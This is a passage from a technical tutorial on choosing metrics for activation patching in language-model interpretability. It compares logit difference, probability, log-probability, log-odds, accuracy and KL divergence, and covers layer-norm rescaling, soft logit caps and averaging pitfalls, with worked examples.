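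To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, first with layer norm free to respond and then with its scale fixed. For 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results hardly differed. For entropy neurons, layer norm's response accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and for 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models. One neuron in GPT-2 small has an especially large effect when a passage repeats and the model becomes confident about what comes next. Holding the neuron down to its average from the first occurrence cut the entropy by up to 70%.

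These experiments measured loss and entropy, but the effect on logit difference follows from the formula. If switching on an entropy neuron lengthens the stream by 10%, a logit difference of 3 in a clean run falls to 2.73, which looks like damage to the behaviour. A difference of −3 in a corrupted run rises to −2.73, which looks like a slight recovery. Direct logit attribution gives the same neuron a share close to zero because it treats $s$ as fixed.

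Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing layer norm during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most. With $s$ frozen, a change in the final stream has a strictly proportional effect on the logit difference. However, freezing also removes most of an entropy neuron's effect. Running each patch with and without freezing, as Stolfo and colleagues did, doubles the computation but shows how much of the effect comes from rescaling.

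### Models that cap their logits

In some models the logits themselves level off. Google's Gemma 2 models apply a soft cap, which, according to their technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), replaces each raw logit $z$ with

$$c \tanh(z/c), \qquad c = 30$$

before the softmax. (The same function with $c = 50$ limits the scores inside each attention layer.) The tanh function is S-shaped. Near zero it returns its input almost unchanged, and for large inputs it flattens out at 1 or −1, so every capped logit lies between −30 and 30.

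The difference between two capped logits is

$$c\left[\tanh(z_a/c) - \tanh(z_b/c)\right] \approx (z_a - z_b)\left(1 - \tanh^2(m/c)\right),$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two raw logits and the approximation holds when they are close together. The factor on the right is the slope of the cap, which is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as the logits grow. Measured against a foil with a logit of 0, raw differences of 15, 30 and 60 shrink to 13.9, 22.8 and 28.9. But the cap also compresses small differences between large logits. In each row below, the raw difference is 3 (the last column comes from unrounded values).

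| Raw logits | Capped logits | Capped difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 2.99 and 0 | 2.99 |
| 15 and 12 | 13.86 and 11.40 | 2.47 |
| 33 and 30 | 24.01 and 22.85 | 1.17 |
| 45 and 42 | 27.15 and 26.56 | 0.59 |

With a cap, an equal change to both tokens' raw logits no longer cancels in the logit difference. If patch C from the made-up example lowers raw logits of 15 and 12 by 4 each, the difference under Gemma 2's cap rises from 2.47 to 2.72, because the lower logits lie on a steeper part of the curve. This rise reflects a real change in the model's odds between the two names, not a measurement error, but it means that a component that treats both names alike can affect the metric.

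Gemma 2's logits lie well inside the flattened range. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) patched Gemma 2 between pairs of inputs and found that, halfway between the two final states, the raw logits of the two answers had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or about 42. The slope there is 0.22, so a component that changes the raw difference by 1 changes the capped difference by only about 0.2.

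They then removed the cap and kept the weights, inputs and internal states the same. On the median task, the error in a linear approximation of the effect of swapping the whole input fell from about 6% to about 3%, in line with three other model families. These errors are small because the approximation already accounts for the slope at the halfway point. Direct logit attribution on the raw logits doesn't account for the slope, and at this depth it would overstate a component's effect on the capped difference several times over. Attribution is best done on the raw logits, but changes in the model's odds should be calculated from the capped values.

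Soft caps are still in use. *Gemma 2* dates from 2024, but a configuration file for a Gemma 4 model that a third party published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, also sets a final cap of 30. So does the Hugging Face configuration of rnj-1, a model from the company EssentialAI, which leaves its attention scores uncapped. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model for mathematical reasoning, describes a lopsided variant,

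$$\tilde z = 23\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{z+5}{7.5}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the final logits lie between 0 and 23. Even at its steepest point this curve has a slope of only 0.77, so it compresses every difference. The stated purpose is more stable training. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) examines whether a different way of updating the weights could also keep the logits from growing, by training models in the style of Gemma 3 with and without a final cap. The practice thus varies even among closely related models. Anyone who can patch a model has its files, and the setting takes a moment to look up.

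### Comparing one model with another

A patching effect of 2 logits may be most of one model's total logit difference and a small part of another's. If fine-tuning only multiplied all of a model's logits by 1.5, each component would still contribute the same share of the logit difference, but every patching effect would be 1.5 times as large. The larger effects would reflect a real increase in the model's confidence, but they wouldn't show that any component had become more important relative to the others.

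Tanyel and Ayvaz report an intervention whose effect is similar across four models in raw log-odds but differs relative to the effect of replacing the whole input. They used sentences about words like "ever", which fit after an opening "No" but not after "The". Replacing the whole input changed the log-odds between two continuations by 5.1 to 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9b, and by 8.7 in Gemma 2. They also trained an intervention that replaces only the part of the final state lying along one direction. It changed the log-odds by 7.6 to 8.1 across the four models, which is roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times the effect of replacing the whole input in the first three and about 0.9 times in Gemma 2. The raw values alone therefore don't show that the intervention overshoots in three models and falls short in the fourth.

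### What normalisation removes

The usual way to correct for scale is to divide the patching effect by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, which gives the normalised effect. Multiplying the logit difference in the clean, corrupted and patched runs by the same factor scales both the effect and the gap by that factor, so it cancels. A fine-tuned model with logits 1.5 times as large as the original's would therefore get the same scores.

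A rescaling that occurs only in the patched run doesn't cancel, because it changes the patched logit difference but not the clean or corrupted one. Suppose the clean difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −3. A patch that carries no information about the answer but makes the residual stream 10% longer gives a difference of −2.73 and a score of 0.05 instead of 0. The same lengthening reduces a patched difference of 2 to 1.82, and the score falls from 0.83 to 0.80. Normalisation therefore doesn't remove layer-norm effects like those Rushing and Nanda measured, and these effects can raise or lower a score.

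Normalisation doesn't remove the distortion from soft caps either, because the amount of compression depends on how large the logits are in each run. Suppose the raw logits of "Mary" and "John" are 45 and 42 in the clean run and 42 and 45 in the corrupted run. A patch that lowers both by 12 in the corrupted run leaves the raw difference at −3 and should score 0. With Gemma 2's cap, the capped difference goes from −0.59 to −1.17, and the normalised effect is −0.48.

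Scores below 0 or above 1 can be valid. Denoising a negative component lowers the correct answer's logit, so its score is below 0. If some parts of a model have negative scores, others can exceed 1 even when patching everything together gives exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove an approximate version of this for a single internal state. If the state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. To that approximation, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has the opposite effect.

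Researchers have often taken a higher score as better evidence, but Tanyel and Ayvaz's results give reason for caution. In earlier work on sentiment that they re-examine, a single trained direction recovers 109.8% of the logit difference, although patching the entire state recovers exactly 100%. Clipping the score at 1 would hide this excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most such excesses to how researchers train the directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the other answer as likely as possible changed the log-odds on movie reviews 3.0 times as much as replacing the whole input did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Directions trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input typically produced 0.94 to 1.00 times that effect. They propose reporting the effect of patching the whole state at the same place alongside the effect of patching any trained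 part of it.

### Small denominators and the order of averaging

The denominator causes trouble when it is close to zero. This happens when the model hardly distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, or, if the score is simply a circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, when the full model has almost no preference. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives

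$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.1)/2} = \frac{2}{2.05} \approx 98\%.$$

Dividing first and then averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{0.1}\right) = \frac{0.75 + 10}{2} \approx 538\%.$$

The same four measurements give the circuit either a nearly perfect score or an absurd one, depending on this choice. Researchers have found that published scores for the IOI circuit are also sensitive to it.

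Neither figure describes the circuit well. The circuit's logit difference is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.9 too high on the second, and the ratio of means looks good because these errors nearly cancel. The ratio of means is an average of the per-prompt ratios, weighted by the full model's logit difference. Here the first prompt's ratio of 0.75 has a weight of 97.6%, and the second prompt's ratio of 10 has a weight of 2.4%. This weighting keeps the result stable but, like averaging raw differences, gives the most influence to prompts on which the model is already nearly certain.

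The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, and a single ratio with a small denominator can dominate the result. If the full model's difference on the second prompt were −0.1 instead of 0.1, that prompt's ratio would be −1000% and the mean about −463%. The ratio of means would change only from 98% to 103%.

Several remedies are available, and they disagree about this toy case almost as much as the two averages do.

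| Summary of the two prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 98% |
| Mean of ratios | 538% |
| Mean of ratios, without prompts where the full model's difference is below 1 | 75% |
| Mean of ratios, each clipped to between 0 and 100% | 88% |
| Median of ratios | 538% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.95 logits |

Filtering out prompts with small denominators removes the extreme values, but the result no longer covers prompts on which the model barely favors the right answer or gets it wrong. Negative components may matter most on these prompts. The threshold is also arbitrary, and changing it slightly can change the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead exclude whole tasks where replacing the input has no clearly positive effect on average, then divide mean effects by mean effects. This avoids choosing prompts one by one, but it still excludes tasks that a model can barely do.

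Clipping keeps every prompt but treats a tenfold overshoot as a perfect score and a strong reversal as no effect. Rushing and Nanda had to use both remedies to estimate that layer norm makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. That effect is close to zero on most tokens, so dividing by it produced values too extreme to interpret. They kept the top 2% of tokens and clipped each share to between 0 and 100%. As they explain, this makes the 30% average ambiguous. Layer norm might make up for 30% of the head's effect on every token, or for more than all of it on 30% of tokens and none of it on the others.

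A median doesn't need a threshold, and with many prompts a few extreme ratios hardly affect it. With only two prompts, it equals the mean, so an extreme ratio affects both equally. The median can also be high when a circuit fails often. For example, a circuit that reproduces 90% of the difference on three prompts out of five and none of it on the other two has a median of 90%. When effects are additive, the mean effects of separate components sum to the mean effect of patching them together, but their median effects may not.

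Raw values involve no division. An average error of 0.95 logits, compared with the full model's average difference of 2.05, shows that the 98% is misleading. But raw values have the problems of scale that normalisation was meant to solve, and an error of 0.95 logits may be large in one model and trivial in another. Reporting the ratio of means with both means and a plot of the individual prompts takes more space than a single score, but it shows whether a high percentage comes from agreement on most prompts or from errors that cancel.

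## Probability and log-probability

Probability lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can report it without normalizing it, and no prompt can dominate an average just because its logits are large. But a component's effect on the probability depends heavily on how likely the answer already was. If the answer and the foil are the only candidates, the probability of the answer is the S-shaped function of the logit difference given earlier. In each row below, a patch raises the logit of the answer by 2.

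| Logit difference | Probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | +0.016 | +1.98 |
| −3 to −1 | 0.047 to 0.269 | +0.222 | +1.74 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | +0.462 | +1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.731 to 0.953 | +0.222 | +0.26 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | +0.016 | +0.02 |

With two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 2 adds 46 percentage points to the answer's probability when the difference starts at −1, but only 1.6 points when it starts at 4. The slope of probability with respect to logit difference is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the answer has a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.99. This formula also holds for a full vocabulary if only the answer's logit changes.

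### Sharp plots from gradual changes

Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the logit difference, taking it from −5 to 5. A plot of the logit difference by layer is a straight line. In a plot of the probability, the fifth and sixth layers account for 47% of the rise, while the first three and last three together account for 23%. Someone who saw only the probability plot might conclude that those two layers determine the model's output.

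Heimersheim and Nanda show how probability can distort a patching effect in GPT-2 medium, using a prompt that asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, a modest increase in logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and past layer 18 the probability hardly changes. They consider most patching effects to be linear and additive in the logits, so on this view the jump comes from using probability as the metric.

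On a single prompt with only two candidate tokens, this distortion can't change how components rank from most helpful to most harmful, because the probability rises whenever the logit difference does. The ranking can change when a researcher averages over prompts. In the earlier example of two ablated heads, X looked three times as important as Y by mean logit difference, but Y looks about a hundred times as important as X by mean probability, because probability gives the most weight to prompts on which the model is undecided.

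Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence that the effects of interventions add up in logits. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a fixed vector to its activations at various strengths, and measured how often its answers matched a persona such as a narcissist. The probability followed an S-curve as the strength increased, as expected if each extra unit of the vector adds a constant amount to the log-odds. When the prompt already contained many examples of the persona, the probability was near its ceiling at every strength. A plot of those prompts alone would suggest that the vector does nothing, but the probabilities were predicted well by a model of steering in which the vector has the same effect on the log-odds for every prompt. The pattern broke down at large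 strengths, so the effects add up only within a range.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a simpler intervention, adding a learned bias directly to the logits. How much a given bias changes a token's probability also depends on the preceding text, so the paper measures the average change in log-probability of the tokens the model goes on to produce.

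### The floor and the ceiling

Because the patched probability has to lie between 0 and 1, the effects in denoising and noising obey

$$-P_{\mathrm{co}}(a) \;\le\; P_{\mathrm{pt}}(a) - P_{\mathrm{co}}(a) \;\le\; 1 - P_{\mathrm{co}}(a),$$

$$-P_{\mathrm{cl}}(a) \;\le\; P_{\mathrm{pt}}(a) - P_{\mathrm{cl}}(a) \;\le\; 1 - P_{\mathrm{cl}}(a).$$

The lower limit in the first line matters most for negative components. Restoring one lowers the answer's probability, which can't fall by more than its value in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda report the average of $P_{\mathrm{co}}(a)$, and therefore the largest possible average drop, for three ways of corrupting IOI prompts. The last two columns of the table show the result of changing the answer's logit by 2, with all other logits fixed, when each average is treated as the probability on a single prompt.

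| Corruption | Probability of the answer | Lowest possible effect | Effect of −2 | Effect of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the second "John" | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.110 | +0.395 |
| Second "John" replaced by "Mary" | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.026 | +0.156 |
| All names replaced by unrelated ones | 0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 | +0.003 |

When the answer is very unlikely, a push of $+\delta$ changes its probability about $e^{\delta}$ times as much as a push of $-\delta$, which is a factor of 7.4 for 2 logits and about 150 for 5. Both effects are tiny in the last row, but a stronger positive push can still have a large effect. A push of +10 would raise the probability there from 0.0005 to 0.92, while no negative push can lower it by more than 0.0005. Zhang and Nanda conclude that probability must fail to detect negative components if the corruption drives the answer's probability to near zero,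 and it did miss such heads in GPT-2 small. Similarly, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a component may push a multiple-choice letter's logit below the average, but after the softmax a low probability looks the same as an average one, since both are close to 0.

Noising from a confident clean run avoids the floor, because the answer has plenty of room to become less likely, but negative components now face a ceiling. Corrupting a negative component raises the probability of the answer, which can rise by no more than $1 - P_{\mathrm{cl}}(a)$. The made-up IOI example shows both limits. Patches A and B change the logit of "Mary" by 2 in the corrupted run, where its probability is 0.047. The other two rows make the same changes in the clean run, where its probability is 0.939.

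| Intervention | Logit of "Mary" | Effect on probability | Effect on log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: restore a helpful component | +2 | +0.219 | +1.74 |
| B: restore a negative component | −2 | −0.040 | −1.96 |
| Corrupt a helpful component | −2 | −0.264 | −0.33 |
| Corrupt a negative component | +2 | +0.052 | +0.05 |

The negative component looks about a fifth as important as an equally strong helpful one when measured by probability, in both noising and denoising. A researcher who ran both experiments would therefore see them agree and become more confident in a wrong conclusion. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to later work. In GPT-2 small, probability should be able to register the effect of negative heads under noising, because the correct name has an average probability of only 49% in the clean run and can therefore rise by up to 51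 percentage points. If a model already gave the correct answer a probability of 99%, it could rise by only 1 point.

Probability can also hide helpful components when the clean run is confident. Suppose the logit difference is 6 and three heads independently contribute 2 each. Corrupting any one of them lowers the probability of the answer by 1.6 percentage points, while corrupting all three lowers it by 50. This discrepancy arises entirely because the probability curve is flat at high logit differences, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the heads back each other up.

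### Log-probability keeps the ceiling

Log-probability is a compromise between the two other scales. It is the answer's logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary,

$$\ln P(a) = z_a - \ln \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

and it is also the negative of the loss that models minimise in training. It has no lower limit, so the floor disappears. Its upper limit is 0, so the ceiling remains. From a clean probability of 0.939, no patch can raise the log-probability by more than 0.063.

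If only the answer's logit changes, the slope of log-probability with respect to that logit is $1-P$. Log-probability therefore tracks the logit almost one for one while the answer is unlikely, and flattens out as the answer becomes near-certain. In Heimersheim and Nanda's GPT-2 medium example, it saturates after layer 17. This flattening affects the two directions of patching differently, as the last column of the table above shows. In denoising, the negative component scores −1.96 and the helpful one 1.74, so log-probability detects both. In noising, the negative component scores only 0.05 and the helpful one −0.33, so the negative component is easy to miss. Denoising is therefore the better choice when using log-probability to look for negative components.

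Log-probability also can't distinguish a rise in the answer's logit from a fall in a likely rival's, as patches A and E showed. It doesn't control for components that affect both names' logits equally, either. Undoing patch C raises both names' logits by 4, which increases the log-probability of "Mary" by 0.57 but leaves the logit difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider log-probability a good metric in general, because it matches their intuition about what good performance means.

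Two recent studies use variants that have their own limits. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. It replaces the hidden states of the reasoning with those from a run without it, measures how far the log-probability of the answer drops, and sets the drop to zero if the answer becomes more likely. This clipping removes evidence of reasoning that works against the answer, which the unclipped change in log-probability could show. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) divides the drop in probability by the patched probability. A patch that makes the model's original answer a hundred times less likely scores 99, while one that doubles its probability scores −0.5. The paper uses this score to find the position where patching disrupts the answer most, which is reasonable, but the average can depend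 on a few extreme cases.

Log-probability reveals changes in very small probabilities, but it can also exaggerate their importance. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to make Gemma 2 2B end a line of verse with a different rhyme word by suppressing internal features for the natural rhyme and activating one for another word. In his best-known example, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. But of 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme, only nine reached 0.1, and 98 stayed below one in a million. On an ordinary probability plot, nearly all of these interventions would appear to be at zero. On a logarithmic scale, even the weakest is visible. It made "city" 86 times as likely as before, a gain of about 4.5 in log-probability, but the resulting probability was still only about 2 in 100 trillion. Jacopin considers results at this level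 mostly noise. A logarithmic metric can nevertheless rank such an intervention above one that raises a probability from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of only 1.1.

### Log-odds and log Bayes factors

The ceiling disappears if log-probability gives way to log-odds, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Forbidden Facts*. The log-odds of the answer are

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{1-P(a)} = z_a - \ln\sum_{v\neq a} e^{z_v}.$$

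The log-odds differ from the log-probability only in leaving the answer itself out of the sum. If a component adds $c$ to the answer's logit and changes nothing else, the log-odds rise by $c$, whatever the starting probability. Patches A and B and their two counterparts in the clean run would each change the log-odds by exactly 2 in absolute value.

*Forbidden Facts* illustrates this with an intervention that raises a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01, but the token's logit and log-odds must each rise by 9.22 to produce this change. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% requires an equally large decrease in both.

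The researchers told Llama-2 chat models to complete a fact truthfully but forbade one word. Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a different word. Log-odds suited this task because a change this large can move the probability from near 1 to near 0, and at both extremes probability changes little as log-odds change. To rank the 1,057 components of the 7B model, the researchers replaced each component's output with its output from the run that forbade the correct answer, held the other components' outputs fixed, and measured the change in log-odds. Patching the top 35 together suppressed the answer as strongly as patching all 1,057.

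*Forbidden Facts* calls the change in log-odds a log Bayes factor, by analogy with someone revising a belief after seeing new evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, independent pieces of evidence each add a fixed amount to the log-odds. If components worked this way, their separate effects would add up to their joint effect. The paper finds that this holds only approximately. The sum is close to the joint effect for small sets of components, especially in the 13B and 70B models, but for large sets the joint effect is larger than the sum. The analogy is therefore a useful guide to the size of an effect, but it doesn't justify adding up the scores of many components.

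Log-odds compare the answer with every other token in the vocabulary, whereas logit difference compares it with a single foil. This makes log-odds less likely to mislead but also less specific. Patch D, which made all the logits equal and recovered half of the logit difference, lowers the log-odds of "Mary" by 7.8. Patch C lowers them by 2.6 but leaves the logit difference unchanged. However, patch E, which only lowers the logit of "John", raises the log-odds of "Mary" by 1.9, almost as much as patch A does. Log-odds are therefore no better than log-probability at distinguishing a rise in the answer's logit from a fall in a rival's.

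Researchers also use the name "log-odds" for other quantities. The log-odds of the answer against one foil are the logit difference. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), a patching study of Pythia 1B, uses a "log-odds ratio" that compares the probability of one token on two different inputs, before and after the intervention. This ratio involves no competing token, so it saturates like log-probability when the token becomes very likely.

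### Where probability is the better measure

Probability is still a good description of what a model does. When a model samples at the default temperature of 1, it chooses each token with the probability that the softmax assigns. If a patch lowers the probability of the right answer from 94% to 53%, the model would now be wrong 47% of the time. The same change is a fall of 2.6 in log-odds, but few readers could say whether that is a lot. The step from 99% to 99.9999% looks small in probability because a user who asks a hundred questions would hardly notice it. It matters to someone who studies rare failures across millions of answers, but the error rate is a better measure for that purpose, since it falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

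Probability also reflects the damage that logit difference missed under patch C and scored as recovery under patches D and F. The difference between two probabilities loses some of these advantages. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, subtracts the probability of the wrong truth value from that of the right one. If "True" and "False" are the only serious candidates, the result is $2P(a)-1$, which has the same S-shape and the same floor as $P(a)$, with every effect doubled. However, a wrecked output now counts as partial recovery. Under patch D, the difference rises from −0.89 to 0, halfway to its clean value of 0.89, as it did for logit difference. *Beyond Patching* reports the probability difference alongside logit difference because it has fixed limits and reflects probability absorbed by other tokens. It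 reflects that probability only in part, since patch F scores 50% on it instead of the 100% it scores on logit difference, which is still too high for a model that has stopped naming anyone.

Wiegreffe and colleagues add that probabilities make models with different logit scales comparable. This is true for their outputs, but less so for their components. Suppose a head contributes a third of the logit difference in two models, and the difference is 3 in the first and 4.5 in the second. Removing the head lowers the probability of the answer by 7.2 points in the first model and 3.6 in the second, so the head looks half as important in the more confident model even though it contributes the same share of the logit difference.

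### Accuracy as a threshold on the logits

Accuracy is coarser still, because it records only whether the answer scores highest. It jumps when the answer gains or loses first place and is otherwise constant. In the GPT-2 medium example, the answer's rank changes only around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competing tokens.

In one of his early attempts to change the rhyme, Jacopin replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt that called for the other rhyme. Before the patch, the original word led the intended word by about 25 logits. The patch lowered the original word's logit by 9.72, but the intended word never became the top prediction, so the success rate was 0%. Jacopin concludes that checking the top prediction was the wrong metric and recommends tracking the probability of the intended word instead. That would hardly have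 helped with this patch. If the intended word's logit stayed the same, the word was still about 15 logits behind, and its probability was below one in a million. Only a measure on a logarithmic scale would have shown how far the patch had closed the gap.

Some studies avoid the problem by pairing a threshold with a continuous measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* uses a relative logit measure and also checks whether a patch makes the correct option the highest of four. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports both a logit difference and how often the model's first token changes. The rate of change needs no correct answer, so it suits statements of confidence, but it doesn't show whether a change is for the better or worse.

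Accuracy is most useful for testing a finished hypothesis. If a proposed set of components is supposed to be enough for a task, a researcher can disable everything else and check whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend discrete metrics for this kind of confirmation, since getting the right answer is in some sense what everyone cares about. They also expect all reasonable metrics to agree at that stage, so it is worth computing at least one more. For example, suppose there are two candidate answers, and on every prompt the right one's logit is higher by 4 in the full model but by only 0.5 with the proposed components alone. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, but the probability of the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.62, and seven-eighths of the logit difference is lost. The proposed components are enough to choose the right answer, but most of the model's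 confidence in it comes from other components.

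## KL divergence from the clean run

KL divergence compares the patched run's whole output distribution with the clean run's, so unlike the earlier metrics, it doesn't require the researcher to choose an answer token or a foil. But it doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse at the task, and small shifts in the distribution add very little to it.

### Which distribution comes first

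The definition given earlier, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{cl}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{pt}})$, puts the clean distribution first, as is usual. Conmy and colleagues likewise put the full model first and the partly ablated model second, and they average the result over prompts. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{pt}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{cl}})$, inverts the ratio of clean to patched probabilities and weights each token by its patched probability instead of its clean one.

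Suppose the clean run gives two continuations 50% each, and a patch changes this to 99.9% and 0.1%. The standard divergence is 2.76 nats, while the reversed one is only 0.69. If the clean run gives 99.9% and 0.1% and the patched run gives 50% each, the two values swap. The standard order therefore penalises a patch most for nearly ruling out something that was likely in the clean run, while the reversed order penalises it most for making something likely that the clean run had nearly ruled out. Patch C, which lowers the logits of both names by 4 in the clean run, has a standard divergence of 0.515 but a reversed one of 1.204, because it raises the total probability of the other tokens from 1.4% to 44%.

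The standard order suits most patching experiments because they try to explain what the clean run does, and because it weights tokens by the clean run's probabilities, which are the same for every patch. However, the order is easy to reverse by mistake in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, describe how its function `F.kl_div(x, t)` computes $t(\ln t - x)$ for each token, where $x$ is a log-probability and $t$ a probability. The distribution that comes first in the KL formula is therefore the function's second argument, and passing the clean run first gives the reversed divergence.

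### KL and the change in loss

A model's cross-entropy loss on a text is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. If that token is $y$, an intervention changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{P_{\mathrm{cl}}(y)}{P_{\mathrm{pt}}(y)}.$$

The change in loss is easy to confuse with the KL divergence because both use the log ratio between the clean and intervened probabilities. The change in loss uses the ratio for one token, whereas KL averages it over the whole vocabulary.

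For example, suppose a noising patch disables a negative component and so raises the logit of "Mary" from 15 to 17 in the clean run. The loss falls by 0.054 if the text continues with "Mary" and rises by 1.946 if it continues with any other token. Weighting these changes by the clean probabilities, 0.939 and 0.061, gives a KL divergence of 0.068. The lower loss on "Mary" shows that the patch improves the prediction of the correct name, while the KL divergence shows only that the output changed.

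If the next tokens were samples from the clean model, the average change in loss would equal the average KL divergence. This is because the cross-entropy of one model's predictions under another model's distribution equals the second model's entropy plus the KL divergence between them, an identity that Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026) use in a proof in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*. On human-written text, the two averages differ to the extent that the clean model predicts the text badly. An ablation that removes a consistent error in the clean model's predictions lowers the loss on such text but still has a positive KL divergence.

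Neither measure can replace the other. Testing whether a component is useful requires the loss or another measure of task performance, while testing whether a reduced model behaves like the original, including where the original is wrong, requires comparing its predictions with the original's.

### What a comparison of whole outputs catches

Two of the three patches that scored too well on logit difference score badly on KL divergence. In the corrupted run, the divergence is 2.676 nats. Patch F restores the clean logits of both names, which counts as a perfect recovery on logit difference, but it also makes "the" the near-certain continuation and raises the divergence to 9.937. Its effect, measured as the reduction in divergence, is therefore −7.26. Patch D, which makes all logits equal, has an effect of −7.73. The third, patch E, lowers the logit of "John" by 2 and still scores well. Its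 effect is +1.58, almost the same as the +1.62 of patch A, which raises the logit of "Mary" by 2.

KL can also be used on ordinary text, where no one has defined a correct answer and a logit difference would need a suitable foil at every position. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) cites an example from Gurnee's work on sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Replacing an early GPT-2 activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, measured by KL, than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original.

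A disadvantage of KL is that it includes changes unrelated to the question. Patch C has an effect of 0.515 even though it leaves the model's preference between the two names unchanged. This matters in real IOI experiments because GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the weight in an average KL score on this task falls on other tokens. A component that affects whether the sentence continues with "the" or "his" can score higher than one that helps choose the name.

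Noising with KL also gives positive scores to both helpful and negative components. KL can therefore register a negative component that probability misses, but a researcher needs a second metric to tell which kind it is. The two kinds also get different scores for logit shifts of the same size, unless the shifts are small. Lowering the logit of "Mary" by 2 from the clean run gives a KL of 0.208, about three times the 0.068 from raising it by 2.

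In denoising, the sign of the effect on KL shows whether the patch moved the output towards the clean run, not whether the model got better. Since KL can't fall below 0, the normalised effect can't exceed 1. A patch that makes the model more confident in the right answer than it was in the clean run scores less than 1, just as an incomplete recovery does.

### Small shifts and the square law

To see how KL behaves near the clean run, let $\delta_v$ be the change in token $v$'s logit. Each patched probability is the clean one multiplied by $e^{\delta_v}$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Substituting this into the definition gives

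$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\Big(\sum_v P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)\,e^{\delta_v}\Big) - \sum_v P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)\,\delta_v.$$

If the changes are small, the first-order parts of the two terms cancel, and what remains is half the variance of the logit changes under the clean distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)\,(\delta_v - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_v P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)\,\delta_v.$$

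Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, the answer has a clean probability of $p$, and the patch changes the logit difference by $d$. The variance is then $p(1-p)d^2$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

Doubling a small shift in the logit difference quadruples the KL divergence, so a component that moves the logit difference by 0.2 looks four times as important as one that moves it by 0.1. The same small shift also counts about 5.5 times as much when $p$ is 0.5 as when $p$ is 0.953 (a logit difference of 3), because $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. For small shifts, KL therefore gives the most weight to prompts on which the model is undecided, as probability does.

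The exact values show how this changes as the shift grows.

| Fall in logit difference | KL if $p$ was 0.5 | KL if $p$ was 0.953 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00023 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.170 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.325 | 1.075 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 3.307 | 4.579 | 0.7 |

For large falls in the answer's logit, KL grows by about $p$ nats for each further logit, so the same fall produces a higher score when the clean run was more confident. As the patched probability of a likely clean answer approaches zero, KL grows without bound, and a single prompt can dominate an average. If 99 prompts have a KL of 0.01 and one has a KL of 10, that one accounts for 91% of the mean.

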